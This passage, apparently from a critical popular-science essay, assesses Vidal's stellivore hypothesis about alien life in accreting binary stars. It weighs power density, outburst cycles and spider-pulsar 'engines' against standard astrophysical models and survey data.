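Hanson and colleagues use R for the number of quiet civilizations per grabby one. Each quiet civilization has a 1/R chance of giving rise to a grabby one within about ten million years. When one of them asked people on Twitter about humanity's chances of doing so, the median answer was 40 percent, which corresponds to R ≈ 2.5.

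Finding quiet neighbors requires a much higher ratio. With n = 6 and expansion at close to the speed of light, R must exceed 10,000 before we should expect even one other quiet civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy. If such civilizations last a million years, R must exceed ten million before we should expect one to be active now. Stellivores would last far longer, so the threshold of 10,000 suits them better.

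Neither Vidal nor Hanson's group has applied the ratio to stellivores, but the calculation is short. The required R rises in proportion to the number of civilizations, so a thousand stellivores that arose independently would need

R ≈ 10,000 × 1,000 = 10 million

At half the speed of light, the figure falls by a factor of eight, to a little over one million. It would be higher if only some quiet civilizations became stellivores. On these numbers, at most about one civilization in a million could ever start expanding, even though stellivores would have the energy to do so for hundreds of millions of years.

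Such a ratio isn't impossible. Hanson and colleagues note that the self-indication assumption, a common rule for reasoning about our own existence, gives more weight to possibilities with more observers and therefore favors large values of R. The thousand stellivores might also share a single origin. They would then count as one civilization in the calculation, and R would need to be only about 10,000. But their ancestors would have had to spread across the galaxy, since the known accreting binaries are scattered through it. Vidal can explain a thousand stellivores by near-universal restraint or by a history of expansion, but both explanations have drawbacks for him.

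### Why galaxies look natural

The waste heat of a civilization that used most of the starlight in a galaxy would make the whole galaxy glow in the infrared. The G-HAT survey (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies) looked for this glow in data from NASA's WISE space telescope. In 2015 Roger Griffith and colleagues reported on about 100,000 galaxies. None converted more than 85 percent of its starlight into mid-infrared radiation, and only 50 were bright enough to be converting more than half, though dust warmed by newborn stars produces the same glow. The same year, Erik Zackrisson and colleagues picked out galaxies that were too dim for their rotation speed and checked them for excess infrared. Vidal and colleagues report no promising candidates from any of these searches.

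They interpret the failures as a sign that Type III civilizations usually concentrate instead of spreading out. The results are equally consistent with there being no Type III civilizations. A civilization could also escape detection by using only a small share of its galaxy's light or releasing its heat at temperatures too low for WISE to pick up.

Hanson's model also predicts an empty sky, because of a selection effect. If a civilization expands at nearly the speed of light, its frontier arrives soon after the first light that would reveal it, so in almost every place that light has reached, the civilization has already arrived and prevented observers from evolving. Below about a third of the speed of light, this effect is too weak, and most newly arisen civilizations would see huge altered regions in their skies. Hanson and colleagues therefore conclude that grabby civilizations expand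 fast. Because they inferred the speed from the empty sky, they can't also count the empty sky as a successful prediction.

The infrared surveys could not have tested the model properly either. Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations arise about once per million galaxies, and Griffith and colleagues examined only a tenth that many. Hanson and colleagues also admit that the changes these civilizations make might be too subtle for anyone to have noticed so far. If so, expansion could be slower, and astronomers might find the civilizations' borders as long circular arcs across the sky.

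## Are the candidate stars alive or only physics?

Astronomers have already measured the masses and gas flows of many candidate stars, so they can examine stellivores more directly than distant expanding civilizations. Vidal and Kadian use these measurements to calculate how much energy passes through each compact object per kilogram. They propose this quantity, which they call power density, as a sign of life that does not depend on any particular chemistry.

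### Watts per kilogram

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson argues that power density has risen throughout cosmic history as more complex things have appeared. The Sun's power density is only about 0.0002 watts per kilogram, because its huge output is spread over an enormous mass. The figure is about 2 for a human body and about 50 for modern society.

For an accreting object, the formula is

power density = ηṀc² / M

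where Ṁ is the mass of gas that the object takes in each second, M is the object's own mass, c is the speed of light, and η is the efficiency, the share of the gas's mass-energy that comes out as usable energy. The neutron star 4U 1608-52 takes in about 1.5×10¹³ kilograms per second and has an assumed mass of 2.78×10³⁰ kilograms. With an efficiency of 0.1, its power density is

0.1 × (1.5×10¹³) × (3×10⁸)² / (2.78×10³⁰) ≈ 0.05 W/kg

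Vidal and Kadian leave out the mass of the companion star because their hypothesis treats the companion only as food. The table lists their averages for each kind of object and the medians of the same data.

| Accreting objects | Number | Assumed efficiency | Average (W/kg) | Median (W/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White dwarfs | 130 | 0.007 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Neutron stars | 30 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
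| Black holes in binaries | 19 | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Supermassive black holes | 16 | 0.057 | 0.48 | 0.14 |

Vidal and Kadian suggest that power density may rise from white dwarfs to neutron stars to black holes, in line with the Barrow scale. But a few very bright objects pull up the averages, and the medians don't follow that order. The typical black hole in a binary has only a fifth of the power density of the typical neutron star.

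The white-dwarf figures also depend on the assumption that the gas fuses after it lands. If only the energy released by its fall counts, the average drops about thirtyfold, to 0.0048 W/kg.

The accretion rates are uncertain too. In *Revisiting a fundamental test of the disc instability model for X-ray binaries*, Coriat, Fender and Dubus (2012) found a rate for 4U 1608-52 four times the one above. For another neutron star, SAX J1808.4-3658, their rate is about an eighth of Vidal and Kadian's.

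### High scores without life

Vidal and Kadian compare their candidates with systems they don't suspect of being alive. Young stars that are still gathering gas score clearly lower than the candidates. But supermassive black holes score as high as anything in the sample, and so do the nova-like variables, which are white dwarfs that accrete steadily. The 20 nova-likes average 0.52 W/kg, compared with 0.08 W/kg for the other 110 white dwarfs.

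The neutron stars show the same pattern. Coriat and colleagues' sample, which separates steady sources from intermittent ones, includes thirteen of them. On Vidal and Kadian's figures, the median power density is 0.16 W/kg for the seven steady neutron stars and 0.04 W/kg for the six intermittent ones. Vidal and Kadian list the black holes Cygnus X-1, LMC X-1 and LMC X-3 as intermittent, but Coriat and colleagues class all three as steady. Without them, the black-hole average falls from 0.41 to 0.26 W/kg. Power density therefore tends to be higher in the steady binaries, which Vidal excludes, than in the intermittent ones, which he considers candidates.

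Such different objects score alike because the Eddington limit on their brightness is proportional to their mass. Light from the infalling gas pushes outward on the gas behind it, and above this limit the push overcomes gravity. For hydrogen, the limit is about 6 W/kg, whether the object is a neutron star or a giant black hole. Any compact object with enough gas can therefore come close to the score of a human body. Some ordinary stars can too. Rigel is roughly 100,000 times as luminous as the Sun and 20 times as heavy, which gives it about 1 W/kg.

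Vidal and Kadian accept that high power density isn't enough to show that something is alive, but they consider it necessary. Whether a living system meets that condition depends on where one draws its boundary. They calculate that the whole Earth, seen from space, has a power density of about 0.00000003 W/kg, thousands of times less than the Sun's. A distant astronomer searching for high power density would therefore miss the one planet known to have life.

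### Why the gas flow switches on and off

Power density can't identify the candidates, so much of the case rests on signs that something controls the flow of energy. Vidal's main sign is that accretion switches on and off. Astronomers already explain this with the disc instability model, and Vidal and Kadian took their data on white dwarfs and black holes from papers that tested that model.

In the model, gas from the companion collects in a cool disc. As more gas arrives, the disc warms until its hydrogen atoms begin to lose their electrons. The gas then traps heat much better and warms further. Friction in the disc also increases, so gas falls inward faster than the companion replaces it, and the disc brightens. The disc then drains and cools, the hydrogen atoms re-form, and gas starts to collect again.

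If the companion supplies gas fast enough, the whole disc stays hot and the cycle never starts. For white dwarfs, Dubus, Otulakowska-Hypka and Lasota (2018), in *Testing the disk instability model of cataclysmic variables*, give the threshold as approximately

Ṁ_crit ≈ 3.5×10¹³ × P¹·⁶ kg/s

where P is the orbital period in hours, which indicates the size of the disc. A binary with a four-hour orbit should be steady if it receives more than about 3.2×10¹⁴ kilograms per second, and should have outbursts if it receives less.

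Dubus and colleagues checked this against about 130 white dwarfs, using distances from the Gaia satellite and years of brightness records. All but one of the dwarf novae, which have outbursts, fell on the unstable side of the line or within the margin of error. The exception was CN Orionis, and they suspect that the amount of dust between it and Earth was overestimated. Nova-likes fell on the stable side, with a few borderline cases. The only clear exception was AE Aquarii, whose white dwarf spins so fast that it flings gas out of the system, which makes the supply look smaller than it is.

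For a while, the model seemed to fail this kind of test. A Hubble Space Telescope measurement placed SS Cygni, the archetypal dwarf nova, so far away that its gas supply should have kept it steady. In 2013, a radio measurement gave a shorter distance, at which SS Cygni should be unstable, as the model requires.

In X-ray binaries, X-rays from the centre heat the outer disc and lower the threshold by a factor of roughly ten. With this heating included, Coriat and colleagues found very good agreement for 29 neutron stars. The only exception was Cygnus X-2, which has been bright since its discovery, though the model predicts that it should switch off. They calculate that its disc could hold enough gas for an outburst of 80 years or more, and astronomers had known the source for only 46. The 23 black holes also fit, but few of them are steady, so they test the threshold less well. In the later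 review *Black hole accretion discs* (2015), all the intermittent black-hole binaries with light companions lie on the unstable side of the threshold.

The model doesn't reproduce every plateau and rebrightening, and physicists still have to assume how strong the friction is. It also doesn't apply to polars, which have no disc. Vidal and Kadian suggest that a civilization in a polar could control its intake by tilting the white dwarf's magnetic field.

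For binaries with discs, a model can predict which ones have recurring outbursts from the orbital period and gas supply alone. A civilization might adjust the gas supply, but we don't need one to explain the outbursts. A binary that had outbursts when its disc should be stable, or stayed quiet when it should erupt, would be better evidence of control. Dubus and colleagues looked for systems that would challenge the model and found none.

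### Stored fuel and warning bursts

Vidal and Kadian see another possible sign of control in the nuclear bursts of neutron stars. In most of these stars, bursts become rarer as the star accretes fuel faster. Many also burst too seldom to burn all the gas they take in. Vidal and Kadian suggest that the stars keep reserves and use some of the energy for growth and maintenance. The astronomers they cite propose that slower nuclear burning between bursts uses up the rest of the fuel without an explosion.

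Some bursts come within about five minutes of the previous one, too soon for enough new gas to have arrived. Specialists infer that the first burst leaves some fuel behind, which then reignites. So the star has a reserve, but fuel can build up without anyone managing it, as dead wood does in a forest before a fire.

Vidal and Kadian's most intriguing examples involve timing. In three neutron stars, a weak burst comes a few seconds before a normal one. In the white-dwarf binary T Coronae Borealis, accretion dropped before a nova, and the astronomer Bradley Schaefer has asked how the drop could anticipate or trigger the explosion. Vidal and Kadian point out that anticipation is a hallmark of life. However, physical processes can also produce early signals, such as the small foreshocks before some earthquakes. The observations would be better evidence of life if the early signal changed with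 circumstances in a way that protected the star.

Vidal and Kadian also cite cases where astronomers have to finely tune their models. For example, simulations of how millisecond pulsars form match the observed orbits only if the original orbits fell within a very narrow range. Living things have to keep their internal conditions within narrow limits, but the need for tuning may just mean that the model is wrong. The team that ran these simulations also proposed a different natural model that reduces the problem.

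### Candles, geysers and the default explanation

A burning candle has a power density of about 100 W/kg, far higher than that of any candidate star. Vidal and Kadian reply that people make candles, that a candle doesn't switch itself on and off, and that it stops for good when the wax runs out. This reply would be fair if switching on and off required control, but an accretion disc switches on and off without it.

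Vidal and Kadian consider a geyser a harder case because it has feedback. At Old Faithful in Yellowstone, underground water heats until steam pressure pushes out the column of water above it. The eruption lets in new water and the process starts again. They answer that a geyser does not transform energy, that its eruptions are more predictable than those of the binaries, and that living things have many feedback loops instead of one.

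None of these differences helps much. A geyser also transforms energy, by turning heat into motion. Irregular timing is not a sign of control, since a good thermostat keeps to a regular pattern. More than one feedback loop can also arise naturally. In an X-ray binary, the disc has its own instability, and X-rays from the centre affect how the disc behaves. Vidal and Kadian concede that basic models of the binaries resemble models of geysers, but they expect further observation to reveal something more intelligent.

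This disagreement rests on what researchers should assume at the start. Carl Sagan treated extraterrestrials as an explanation of last resort. Vidal thinks researchers should assume neither a natural nor an artificial origin by default. He and Kadian warn that a physical description will never fail outright, because living things obey physics too. Such a description can be correct and still leave out what is interesting, as it would if it said only that Albert Einstein was 172 centimeters tall.

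Vidal's rule is reasonable advice about which ideas to investigate, but it doesn't make both explanations equally likely. Astronomers can use a disc's size and gas supply to predict whether it will have outbursts, whereas nobody could predict Einstein's work from his height. Vidal has no comparable model for predicting what a particular stellivore will do next. In their review, Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that standard models already explain many observations of these binaries.

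### Spider pulsars as engines

Vidal's most specific predictions concern stellivores that have nearly run out of food. He expects them to travel to another star and take their home with them. His candidates are spider pulsars, neutron stars that spin hundreds of times a second and are evaporating a light companion with their radiation. Astronomers know of more than 100, according to the catalogue *SpiderCat* (2025). They call a spider a black widow if the companion has less than a tenth of the Sun's mass, and a redback if it is heavier.

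In 2024 Vidal proposed that a civilization could use such a binary as a rocket, with the neutron star as the payload and the companion as the propellant. Centauri Dreams' *Star Harvest* (2024) points out that the passengers would be a postbiological intelligence on the neutron star. The pulsar would heat its companion at the same point in every orbit, so that gas always left in one direction and pushed the binary in the other. Heating it at a different point would steer the binary within its orbital plane, and heating it unevenly would tilt the plane. To brake, the pulsar would direct the gas forward and perhaps spread a magnetic field to catch thin interstellar gas.

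The rocket equation gives the change in speed as

Δv = v × ln(m₀ / m₁)

where v is the speed of the escaping gas, m₀ is the starting mass and m₁ is the final mass. Suppose a pulsar of 1.78 solar masses evaporates its companion from 0.36 to 0.01 solar masses. If the gas leaves at 753 km/s, the lowest speed at which Vidal estimates it could escape, then

Δv = 753 × ln(2.14 / 1.79) ≈ 134 km/s

That would be a useful speed for interstellar travel, although the calculation assumes that all the gas leaves in the right direction. Observed spiders lose gas much too slowly to reach it. For the original black widow, PSR J1959+2048, Vidal uses a measured gas speed of 2,050 km/s and a loss of about one trillionth of a solar mass per year. He assumes that a tenth of this gas provides thrust. Over 10.7 million years, the binary's speed would change by about one meter per second.

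Vidal suggests that astronomers mostly see spiders while they are cruising, with the engine nearly off. He predicts that some will change their evaporation rate by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The prediction is useful, but even a thousandfold increase would add only about one kilometer per second to this black widow's speed over the same 10.7 million years.

### Are they heading for other stars?

If spiders are looking for food, they should be moving toward nearby stars. In 2023 Vidal and three colleagues tested this with the third data release from Gaia, which has mapped the positions and motions of more than a billion stars. They projected a pulsar's path forward and looked for stars it would pass whose distance from Earth was compatible with its own. They found that PSR J1959+2048 may encounter a star in about 420 years.

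The motions Vidal gives for the two objects imply that they are now about 13 arcseconds apart on the sky, less than a hundredth of the width of the Moon. But one could still be hundreds of light-years farther away than the other, and Vidal admits that both distances are uncertain, so this could be a chance alignment. The test would be convincing if spiders approached stars more often than other objects do when crossing equally crowded parts of the sky.

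This target also creates a problem for the engine. To capture the star, the pulsar would have to match its motion, which at a distance of 5,000 light-years means changing speed by about 230 km/s in 420 years. Under Vidal's most generous assumptions, with gas leaving at three quarters of the speed of light, his engine takes 10.7 million years to produce a speed change of 337 km/s. Measurements of the pulsar's motion published in 1994 and 2022 show no slowing beyond their margins of error.

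Vidal has also noticed that black widows move faster on average than redbacks, and suggests that this is because binaries with less propellant are easier to accelerate. Astronomers usually attribute a pulsar's speed to the kick from a supernova. *Reconciling the Systemic Kicks of Observed Millisecond Pulsars* (Disberg, Bahramian and Mandel, 2026) compares the kicks of these spider pulsars with those of other millisecond pulsars and X-ray binaries.

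*Gaia DR3 limits on stellar engine technosignatures in nearby stars* (2026) describes a more general search for stars that someone is pushing, looking for a steady sideways acceleration in 406,984 stars within about 650 light-years. For nearly the whole sample, it can check only for accelerations of around 2.6×10⁻⁴ m/s². Vidal's most powerful spider engine would produce about 10⁻⁹ m/s², some 260,000 times less, so a search at that level would not detect it.

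PSR J1959+2048 moves almost exactly along its spin axis, which Vidal considers necessary for maximum thrust. He predicts the same alignment in every spider pulsar. Better measurements could test this prediction too, and a few clearly misaligned spider pulsars would refute this version of the engine.

### Pulsars as a navigation system

Travelers might also use millisecond pulsars to navigate. A spacecraft can work out its position by timing the pulses from several of them, much as a phone uses signals from satellites. *Pulsar Positioning System* (Vidal 2017) explains that gas between the stars makes the pulse timing uncertain by about 100 nanoseconds. Light travels 30 meters in that time, so the best possible accuracy is about 30 meters. Practical methods might achieve about 100 meters.

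Vidal asks whether someone built this system. Millisecond pulsars make up about a tenth of known pulsars, keep time about 100,000 times more steadily than ordinary ones, and are spread more evenly around the sky. He proposes looking for signs of design in their distribution, for synchronized pulses, and for information in the pulses, such as galactic coordinates.

The standard explanation for millisecond pulsars is that a neutron star spins faster as it takes gas from a companion star. This fits the observation that about 80 percent of millisecond pulsars have companions, compared with 1 percent of ordinary pulsars. Their usefulness for navigation is little evidence of an artificial origin, since sailors navigated by ordinary stars for centuries. Synchronized pulses from unrelated pulsars would be much harder to explain by natural processes. Vidal adds that even natural pulsars could give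 civilizations a shared standard for time and position.

### Younger galaxies and lighter black holes

In *The Beginning and the End*, Vidal predicts that accreting binaries should become rarer as astronomers look at more distant galaxies. Because their light takes so long to reach us, we see those galaxies as they were when they were younger and civilizations had had less time to develop. But natural binaries also take time to develop, because a star must die before it leaves a compact object. Faint binaries are also harder to see from far away. A simple decline with distance would therefore favor neither explanation.

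The prediction would be more useful if it included a date. Humanity appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed. If stellivores develop from planetary life at a similar pace, there should be hardly any in the first few billion years of the universe. Finding the same kinds of intermittent binaries in galaxies from that period would count against Vidal's preferred origin for them.

He also predicts black holes of less than three solar masses, which he thought the collapse of a star could not produce. Vidal and Kadian's data seem to include one, XTE J1650-500, at 2.73 solar masses, but Coriat and colleagues give that figure as a minimum, so the black hole may be heavier. Such a black hole would also be much weaker evidence for the hypothesis now than when the book appeared. Vidal now cites estimates that a neutron star may collapse at little more than two solar masses, in which case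 these black holes could form naturally.
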